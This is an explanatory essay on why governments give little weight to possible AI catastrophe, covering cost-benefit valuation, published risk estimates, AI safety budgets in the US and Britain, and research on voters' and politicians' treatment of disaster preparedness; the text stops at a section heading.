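# Why governments give little weight to AI catastrophe: short terms in office, discounting and neglected probabilities

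## How a government puts a value on a possible AI catastrophe

Governments build sea walls and stockpile vaccines against dangers that may never arrive, and they have to decide how much protection is worth paying for. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same question. An AI catastrophe is an event caused by advanced AI that kills a large part of humanity or permanently removes human control. Extinction is the extreme case. A risk estimate is a stated probability that such an event will happen within a given period.

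Accepting a risk estimate does not settle how much weight a government gives it. A minister may believe that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% and still rank it below hospital waiting lists without contradicting herself. She must still decide how much money to spend and how much advantage to give up to lower that chance. Security professionals seem to separate the size of the risk from how much of it to accept. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, respondents ranging from former under secretaries to retired admirals and generals compared the risk of an AI catastrophe with the risk they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. A majority put the danger at or above their limit. Because that includes people who put it exactly at their limit, it is not necessarily a majority for stopping.

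### From a probability to a sum of money

Governments already have a way to value a possible AI catastrophe: cost-benefit analysis, which expresses the harm a measure would prevent and the cost of the measure in the same unit, usually money. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley call it a standard tool of government decision-making. They argue that it supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, even if future generations are given no weight.

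Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Richard Posner, then an American federal judge, gave an example in a 2005 article for Project Syndicate, a year after the Indian Ocean tsunami. If a tsunami of that size comes once a century on average and kills 250,000 people, the expected loss is 2,500 deaths a year. A warning system that prevents many of those deaths at moderate cost is worth buying, even though almost every year passes without a tsunami death.

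The value of a statistical life is the sum officials use to price small reductions in the risk of death. Despite its name, it does not put a price on any particular person's life. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh explains that economists calculate it from what people will pay to avoid a small risk. If each of a thousand people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US officials use a figure of about $10 million per life.

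Discounting gives future gains and losses less weight than present ones. The discount rate is the annual percentage used to reduce their value, and Leigh says economists commonly use 3% to 5%. A $100 loss thirty years from now counts as $41 today at 3% and $23 at 5%.

The fourth idea is the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which economists trace to Frank Knight's work of 1921. An insurer who covers houses against fire faces risk, since decades of claims give the odds. Where no such record exists, the insurer faces uncertainty and has to rely on judgment. AI catastrophe is a case of uncertainty. In a September 2026 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, said of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," and added that 10% did not seem unreasonable. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill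 Humans and Explain Their Case*, in International Business Times, quotes the interview.

The case for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is that even a government that refuses to do so must choose a policy. Shulman and Thornley add that the estimate need not be accurate, because it is often enough to know that the danger exceeds some low threshold. This argument works well for cheap measures but less well for expensive ones, where the decision may depend on whether the true probability is 10% or 0.1%.

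### Published risk estimates

The largest body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had recently published at six leading venues. Each respondent received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The broadest version asked about future AI advances causing this outcome at any time, and drew a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The second version added "within the next 100 years", and drew a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The third asked only about human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and drew a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

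That last result is odd, because extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances by any route. Different random groups answered the different versions of the question, and naming a mechanism presumably makes the outcome easier to picture. A minority of very high answers also pulls the mean up to three times the median, so a ministry that uses the mean will calculate an expected loss three times as large as one that uses the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the broadest question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

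Only 15% of those invited took part, so the respondents may simply be people who already worry. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also had a median of 5%. This is a fairly strong reply to the concern about a skewed sample, but it doesn't address the deeper problem that people who know how to build AI may not be good at forecasting. AI Impacts itself asks readers to treat the figures as rough.

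The group ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, the median answer to the broadest question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%. The sample was smaller, at 1,580, and probably underrepresented staff from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts draws on.

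Forecasters asked about a narrower event give lower probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers a panel of experts gave in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gives this a 0.08% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1% and 10%. Because these estimates are conditional, an overall estimate also requires a guess about how fast AI will progress.

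Estimates are much higher when less severe events count as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have more than a 10% probability of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 under business as usual. In this study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, or $100 billion in financial losses with no deaths. A minister who compares its "more than 10%" with the forecasting panel's "1%" is therefore comparing the probabilities of different events.

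Individual insiders have given even higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50% over an unspecified period from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Such personal statements are weaker evidence than a survey, because people who volunteer a number in public are not a random sample.

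Some of the spread in estimates comes from how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates gave answers nearly a million times apart when the question did or didn't include example odds of other unlikely events. A government can therefore find respectable grounds for either a tiny probability or 10%, depending on whether it wants to dismiss the danger or act on it.

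Even agreement on the size of the risk would not settle which policy to adopt. According to Portfolio, 34% of researchers in the 2024 survey said faster global AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34% said slower progress would.

### An illustration: the $10 trillion measure

The following case is an illustration with invented numbers. A country has 100 million people. Its government can take a measure that cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, say from 5% to 4%, and the catastrophe would kill everyone in the country. On average the measure saves one million lives, and at $10 million per life it is worth $10 trillion before any markdown:

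100 million people × 0.01 × $10 million = $10 trillion

That comes to $100,000 per resident, more than most people could pay at once, so the sum measures what the protection is worth at the official price, not what a treasury could raise. It also assumes that one measure cuts the danger from AI alone by a full percentage point, which would be a very large reduction. Shulman and Thornley combine published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and arrive at roughly a 1% chance that an American alive today dies in one of the three within ten years. A cut of a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $100 billion.

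The sum is too small in other respects. It leaves out everyone abroad and everyone not yet born. It also leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, because the value of a statistical life puts a price only on deaths.

There are five competing explanations for why a government would act as if the measure were worth much less than $10 trillion, and each lowers a different part of the sum. The first is the electoral horizon, the period over which an office-holder expects reward or blame for a decision, usually the time to the next election. The second is a high discount rate. The third is probability neglect, which means deciding with little regard to how likely an outcome is. The fourth is crowding out, in which matters that need a decision now displace a rare danger from budgets and agendas. The fifth is the race payoff, the military, economic or political gain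 a state expects from leading in AI or from denying the lead to a rival.

| Explanation | Part of the sum it lowers | Example, starting from $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Short terms in office | Share of the loss that falls within the term | Danger spread evenly over 20 years, horizon of 4 years: $2 trillion |
| High discount rates | Discount factor | Loss 30 years away, rate of 5%: $2.3 trillion |
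| Mishandled small probabilities | Weight given to the probability | Officials treat one point as half a point: $5 trillion |
| Urgent business | Chance of reaching the agenda | One chance in ten: $1 trillion on average |
| Gains from leading in AI | Net benefit after subtracting the race payoff | Measure gives up $12 trillion in gains: minus $2 trillion |

The markdowns multiply together. If a government has the four-year horizon, halves the probability and considers the subject only one time in ten, it will act as though the measure were worth $100 billion, a hundredth of the starting figure. This can happen without any single official doing anything very unusual. However, two of the rows overlap. An office-holder who ignores everything after year four has already excluded the distant losses that a discount rate would shrink, so applying both markdowns in full would overstate the reduction.

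Probability neglect is unusual because it can also raise the estimate. Officials who focus on a vivid disaster and forget how unlikely it is will value the measure at more than $10 trillion. The race payoff is the only entry that can make the result negative, because it is subtracted while the others are multiplied. A government that looked a century ahead and handled every probability correctly could still refuse the measure if it expected to lose enough by adopting it. If governments are refusing for this reason, longer terms of office would not change their decision.

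### Posner's list of causes

In an early article on the subject for Project Syndicate, Posner discussed several of these causes together. He asked why the countries around the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system, when installing sirens and teaching coastal residents the warning signs would have cost far less than the expected losses.

Posner's first explanation was short terms of office. A once-in-a-century tsunami is as likely in the first year of the century as in any other, but the chance that it strikes during a given four-year term is only about 4%. A politician who skips the precautions will therefore escape blame about 96 times in 100. Central governments also have so many matters to deal with that officials ignore any that fall below a high threshold. Posner also blamed free riding, in which small or poor countries wait for large ones to pay, and the large ones hold back to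 avoid rewarding them for waiting. He also cited the weak or corrupt government that keeps many countries poor, and people's general difficulty with low probabilities, which they tend to dismiss. His second example was asteroids. NASA, the American space agency, was spending $4 million a year on mapping the dangerous ones, out of a budget of more than $10 billion.

Short terms, crowding out and probability neglect, three of the five explanations for AI, also help explain why beaches were left without sirens. Discount rates in the economist's sense do not appear in that case, and neither does a race payoff, since no state gains an advantage over its rivals by leaving a beach without sirens. Free riding applies readily to AI, because the residents of the imaginary country are just as safe if a neighbour pays for the measure, and their government may wait to see whether one does. Weak government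 is a poor explanation for AI, because the states where the leading AI companies work are among the most capable in the world.

Posner asserted these causes and did not test them against one another. He could not have used the tsunami to do so, because any one of them would have been enough to leave the coasts without a warning system.

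## Whether governments spend too little by their own rules

All five explanations assume that governments do too little about AI catastrophe. A fair way to check is to judge current budgets by the cost-benefit test that governments already apply to roads and power stations.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) applied this test to the United States, assuming a 1% chance that AI kills any given American. At the official price of a life, avoiding that chance is worth $100,000 per person, as in the imaginary country. That is more than the country's yearly output, or gross domestic product (GDP), of about $85,000 per person. But the $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years, so it makes sense to spread the payment. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading the payment over that period comes to $5,000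 a year, which Jones rounds to 5% of GDP. This is the most the protection could be worth, because it assumes the money removes the entire risk.

Jones also draws a comparison with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. People cut back their activity so sharply that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. He reasons that if avoiding a 0.3% risk was worth that much, avoiding an AI risk that many experts put higher should be worth at least as much. The comparison is suggestive but fairly weak. Much of the loss came from individuals protecting themselves against a virus that was already killing people around them, and no treasury had chosen the figure in advance. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount.

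### Jones's model and a problem with it

Neither sum allows for the possibility that the money achieves little. Jones's model does. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety over a period of about ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. More spending lowers the chance. The person should keep paying until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the rule is:

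s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. With what Jones considers low guesses for the other two terms, the right-hand side is:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

For the full calculation he assumes that half of the 1% risk would remain however much anyone spent, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best level of spending is still 15.8% of GDP a year. Even such inefficient spending looks worthwhile because the official price of a life is so high compared with what people consume in a year. The best level falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. These figures leave out future generations,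 and counting one raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

Since all the inputs are guesses, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing the starting risk from between 0% and 2% and most of the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. In 65% of the runs the best level of spending was at least 1% of GDP a year, and the average was 8.1%. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Hardly any runs fell in between. Whether the best level is high or zero depends largely on how effectively spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

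The model also seems to have a mistake in its units. By Jones's own figures, spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 at the official price of $10 million per life. The equation apparently includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If all ten years of cost are included and Jones's other baseline assumptions are unchanged, the best level of spending is zero at a 1% risk and 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk.

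The simulations use the same equation, so they have the same problem, while the simple calculation of $100,000 per person doesn't. But to justify spending 1% of GDP with that calculation, a government needs a higher risk estimate than Jones used, better safety projects than he assumed, or some concern for later generations. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey did give an estimate of 5%, but for any time in the future rather than the next decade.

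### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley make a more modest case, starting from a list of measures and their costs. They take their risk estimates for the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. They grant that the risk may not stay constant, since the most dangerous years for AI could be more than a decade away.

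Most of the package is for pandemics. Ten years of the Biden administration's biodefence plans, which include prototype vaccines and better protective equipment, would cost $176 billion. A network to monitor rivers and waste water for new pathogens would cost another $122 billion. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for measures against nuclear war, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance. The total is about $320 billion, and they use $400 billion to be safe.

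They assume that all this lowers the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. In the United States, that would save 181,500 lives on average. To be cautious, they use a low official value of $7 million per life and a high official discount rate of 7%, and assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only at the end. The benefit is still $646 billion. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

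The weak point is the assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the assumption without adding evidence for it. We can also learn little about AI from the package as a whole, because AI accounts for only about 3% of its cost. The pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks the size of Covid-19, so a government could accept the whole calculation and still ignore AI. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

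Taken alone, the $10 billion for AI breaks even at the same cautious prices if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000 over the decade. That is far easier to believe than the claim that the United States should spend 15.8% of its output, and it is probably the best argument that governments spend too little.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately avoid appeals to distant generations. Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's long-run future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley reply that this premise would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people now for minuscule reductions in risk. A government might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. Voters would reject such policies, whereas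 those based on cost-benefit analysis rarely require much more than citizens would willingly give. About 80% of the life-years saved by the package would go to Americans already alive.

### What governments spend now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for the US government. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's report on a congressional hearing, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, though the sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. In the same month as the hearing, the government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

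| US spending on AI safety, actual or proposed | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's budget, fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| House bill | $20 million |
| Obernolte's estimate of what CAISI needs | $100 million |
| AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package | up to $1 billion |
| Jones's 1% of GDP | $310 billion |

The last figure comes from Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones, who said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The larger of the two academic proposals is more than 300 times the smaller, though both support the same side of the argument. CAISI's budget is a hundredth of the smaller proposal.

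Britain spends more. Its AI Security Institute, which does similar work, got £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, part of more than £415 million for AI security itemised in *Budget Bytes* (2026) by the industry association techUK. Even if Britain spent all £415 million in a single year, that would be roughly 0.014% of national output.

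Much of that money is for dangers well short of an AI catastrophe. The largest item is £165 million for biosecurity, and £130 million goes to two cyber defence schemes. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, which is closer to catastrophic risk. The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend, is also closer. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million, and its backers included companies and charities, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government justified the 2026 package largely on economic grounds. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argues that the country will realise the gains from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses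 can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats.

The institutes' budgets leave out some public money, such as the $20 million in grants for AI safety research that the US National Science Foundation announced in 2023. But even if American public spending were fifty times CAISI's budget, it would be only half of what Shulman and Thornley allow for AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) put worldwide spending on AI safety and alignment research at close to zero percent of GDP.

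Budgets are an imperfect measure of effort, however. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, neither federal officials nor the leading AI companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI, so a binding rule that costs the treasury almost nothing might change much more than a budget ten times as large.

### Reasons to spend little

A sceptical official can first question the estimates. The 10% for AI is one philosopher's judgment, and the surveys of researchers are not much firmer. The threshold of one in 65,000 is also so low that it's easy to believe a programme clears it, but nobody could tell a programme that lowers the risk by that much from one that lowers it by one in 65 million. Advocates of any plan to prevent a global catastrophe could therefore ask for $10 billion on the same grounds.

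Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued that this kind of ignorance should push spending up. His 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* dealt with warming far beyond anything on record. Where data are thin, the probability of ever worse outcomes may fall more slowly than the harm rises. The sum of each outcome's harm times its probability is then infinite, and cost-benefit analysis justifies giving up almost anything for a little more safety. Weitzman avoided this by capping the worst possible loss, but the answer then depends on where he sets the cap. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special assumptions about the probabilities and how bad people consider ruin to be.

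This problem doesn't arise for Jones or for Shulman and Thornley, because they count a limited number of lives and give each a fixed monetary value, which caps the total loss. Weitzman's argument still supports a narrower conclusion about AI, that an official who can't rule out the worst case shouldn't count it as zero.

Useful projects may also be scarce. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI could use more money, but that experts in testing AI are hard to recruit because private companies pay them so much more. Higher pay would help a small institute, but it would be hard to find enough qualified people to use $310 billion a year. Some evidence suggests that more funding produces results on a small scale. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, and that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list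 several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. However, finding vulnerabilities does not in itself lower the chance of a catastrophe, and funding is not the only difference between the institutes, since the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026.

Some of the most promising measures would use computing power instead of public money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that diverts computing power from its customers to safety research during an 18-month burst of progress. Customers give up services worth about two months of normal use. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Returns this large would clearly justify much more safety work. But Gan assumes the link between computing power and safety, and presents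 the results as a conditional scenario, not an estimate.

The last objection is that AI's benefits may be worth the danger. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept if AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but may kill everyone. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) describes a version in which the danger is 1% a year. Over forty years, that adds up to about one chance in three of extinction, while consumption rises roughly 50-fold. People with log utility would take that gamble.

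Log utility means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption is 1, a 50-fold rise adds log 50, or about 3.9 units. A more risk-averse person gains less from each successive doubling. One common formula for such a person's well-being is a constant minus 1/consumption. The same 50-fold rise then adds only 0.98 units, and no amount of wealth could add more than 1, so this person would accept a much smaller risk of dying in exchange for becoming richer. Jones summarizes the acceptable extinction risk as 33% under log utility and 2% or less under greater risk aversion.

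If AI also cured diseases and halved the ordinary death rate, even quite risk-averse people would accept a 25% risk of extinction, because they care about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. Other assumptions lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year and find that, with moderate risk aversion, developing it is worthwhile only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. A reply to Jones, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, includes the growth that would happen without advanced AI, which makes the gamble less attractive. A government can therefore find a respectable model that supports accepting a risk of 33% or one of only 0.28%, and the choice depends heavily on how risk-averse it assumes its citizens are.

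These models concern whether to develop AI at all. They are relevant to a pause or slowdown, which would delay AI's benefits, but they are a poor reason to refuse CAISI another $90 million, since people have to survive to enjoy those benefits. Jones's two papers are compatible because the earlier one is about whether to develop AI despite the risk, while the later one assumes that AI is coming and is about how much to spend on reducing that risk.

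How much advocates of more spending need to show therefore depends on how much they ask for. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious prices, $100 million a year for a decade breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 650,000. Evidence that testers find dangerous flaws and that companies then fix them would do much to support a claim of that size. Spending 1% of GDP for a decade would have to lower the chance by about half a percentage point to break even. Nobody has published a list of projects that could plausibly do so, and the initial risk would have to be well above half a point.

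The smaller sum is harder to oppose, because doubt about the estimates isn't enough. Opponents would have to show that the danger this decade is close to zero, that extra testing and research would achieve almost nothing, or that a country should let others who would benefit from the same protection pay for it.

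## The case that short terms in office are the cause

A prevention programme can benefit a country but hurt the politician who funds it. The money comes from this year's budget, so voters feel the taxes or the cuts to other services at once. If the programme works, nobody can tell whether it stopped a disaster or whether none was coming. When government testers find a dangerous flaw in an AI model and the company repairs it, the public sees only a model that works normally. And if a politician does nothing, the disaster will probably happen during a successor's term.

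That last claim is a matter of arithmetic. When an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through n years without it is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Period | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| 4 years (one term) | 4% |
| 8 years (two terms) | 8% |
| 20 years | 18% |
| 50 years | 39% |
| 100 years | 63% |

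The 4% chance for one term is Posner's figure for a once-in-a-century tsunami. A second term raises the chance only to 8%, although the country will probably suffer the event within a century. The table assumes the same danger every year, which may be badly wrong for AI if the most dangerous years are close.

A politician's best choice also depends on how voters treat her in the unlucky 4% of cases. They could punish her for failing to prepare or thank her for sending help afterwards.

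### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested how American voters respond to spending on preparedness, which aims to prevent or limit a disaster, and to spending on relief, which goes to victims and rebuilding afterwards. They combined county records of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, damage from events such as storms, floods and earthquakes, and federal spending. They classified each spending programme as relief or preparedness. Compensation for farmers who had lost crops counted as relief, while flood defences and hurricane planning counted as preparedness.

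From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness. Disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year over the same period.

Healy and Malhotra estimated how a county's vote for the president's party changed with relief spending, preparedness spending and damage in the three years before the election. They controlled for the party's previous vote share in the county, lasting differences between counties, and national swings. In effect, they compared each county when it received a lot of money with the same county when it received little.

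Voters rewarded relief spending, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per resident was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it helped local governments with work such as clearing debris.

Damage had no clear effect on the vote either. A president who neglects preparedness may therefore lose few votes when a disaster strikes, and can win some by sending relief payments. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is an exception. The government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still lost heavily in the next two elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered press coverage of the botched rescue effort rather than the payments that followed.

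### The estimate of $15 saved for every dollar

To find out what the neglect costs, Healy and Malhotra compared each county's damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. Spending 1% more went with 0.105% less damage. Nationally, damage averaged $47 billion per four-year cycle, and 1% of the earlier preparedness spending was $6.7 million, so each extra dollar prevented about $7:

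0.00105 × $47 billion ÷ $6.7 million = $7.37

This covers only one cycle, but a levee lasts longer. Adding the later cycles, discounted by 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear, brings the total to about $15.

The estimate is rough, with a standard error implying that the true figure could lie between about $3 and $27. It is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less because governments tend to do the most pressing work first. Still, even $3 saved for every dollar spent is a good return, and *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief from an American research group called the 2035 Initiative, gives expert estimates of $4 to $15.

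These results support the view that elections discourage preparedness, but they give less support to the idea that terms are too short. The $7 saved in a single election cycle is about half of the $15, and a re-elected president could still be in office to take credit for it. Healy and Malhotra also found that voters didn't reward projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, even though the president could easily have claimed credit for them. Voters didn't respond only to what happened just before the election, since relief in the final year had about the same effect as relief over three years. Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because they seem unwilling to spend money before the harm occurs, not because they have short memories. If preparedness wins no votes even when it brings benefits quickly, longer terms might change very little.

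The study has several limits. The government did not hand out the money at random, and counties that had supported the president's party received more relief. Healy and Malhotra controlled for past votes, but something they didn't measure could still have influenced both the money and the vote. Their main results cover presidential elections, and a preliminary look at Senate elections was too imprecise to support a conclusion. Preparedness spending was also less than $2 per resident in most election cycles, so many voters may never have heard of it. Election results can't show whether voters disliked preparedness spending or didn't know about it.

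Malhotra later extended the argument to pandemics, writing in Good Authority, a political science website, that politicians' incentives plausibly explain much of why the United States was so poorly equipped for one. The argument is probably stronger for AI. In 95% of the observations in the county data, at least one damaging natural event had occurred in the three years before the election. If voters who have recently seen a flood don't reward flood defences, they have even less reason to reward protection from something that has never happened.

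### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Voters could behave this way without being short-sighted. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. The voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for the country. They still re-elect those incumbents at very high rates, and would punish any who spent more.

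Suppose, in a much simpler example with invented numbers, that 70 out of 100 politicians are honest and 30 are crooked and want to use prevention budgets to reward their friends. All 30 raise spending. The honest ones raise it only when they find a useful project, which happens half the time, so 35 of them do. Voters see 65 politicians spending more and can't tell which projects are useful. They work out that 30 of the 65, or 46%, are crooked, while everyone who left spending alone is honest, so it makes sense to vote against those who raised it.

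Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs respond by dropping useful projects, which makes higher spending an even stronger sign of dishonesty. Voters know they are getting too little prevention, but replacing the incumbent wouldn't help, because the next politician would face the same suspicion.

Longer terms would give honest and crooked politicians alike more freedom to spend. In this example, voters lack a way to check that the money does some good. They can at least inspect a levee, but it is much harder, even for specialists, to check whether an AI safety research programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

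The model fits much of the evidence on voting and disasters, but that isn't strong support, because voters' ignorance or indifference would also explain why preparedness earns no votes. A better test is to ask people directly whether they want prevention and whether they distrust politicians who provide it.

### Surveys of voters and legislators

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino emphasize that this is less than half, but it is far more than the share the federal government gave. By their count, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received about 3% of the total. But people with no opinion might also split the money evenly, so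 the 48% median doesn't prove that anyone feels strongly.

People who had lived through a disaster were no keener on preparedness than others, and neither were people in counties with heavy recorded damage. More patient people gave preparedness about two percentage points more. This is some evidence that short-sighted voters are part of the problem, though a small part.

Information had a somewhat larger effect. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, this group allocated about $50 million to preparedness, compared with $44 million among people who weren't told this, a modest increase given the size of the claimed savings.

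In a second experiment, respondents considered a local dam that would reduce future flood damage by $20 million. Some read that it would cost $2 million and others $14 million. Support for the cheaper dam was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale. People seem to like prevention in general without paying much attention to what it costs or achieves.

Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022). The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. But the legislators said they respond less to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative, legislators typically assume that the public cares more about relief.

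*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that voters want governments to prevent disasters. In a survey of 2,932 American adults in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A second survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when the pandemic was less prominent, gave similar results.

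Gilens and colleagues then asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election. Each respondent rated governors who had and hadn't raised spending on prevention, and governors who had and hadn't raised spending on relief. The researchers told respondents that any increase had required higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. It increased the share of people who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

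This is the opposite of what Gailmard and Patty predict. Gilens and colleagues also found that the risk of corruption was not a particularly persuasive reason to prefer relief. But the survey defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", so respondents did not have to judge whether the money would serve its purpose, as voters do outside a survey.

The governor in the experiment also had no party, no opponent and no record on jobs or crime, so respondents had little else to judge by. To check whether people vote the way they answer surveys, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to preventing natural disasters between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed 9 of the 11 that legislatures had put on general election ballots (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots over a similar period. The difference means little with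 only 11 cases, but the result counts against the idea that voters are hostile to prevention. However, some of the votes came soon after a disaster. California's 2006 flood defence measure, for example, passed with 64% a year after Katrina, and its supporters cited the hurricane on the ballot.

### Whether voters, politicians or missing information are to blame

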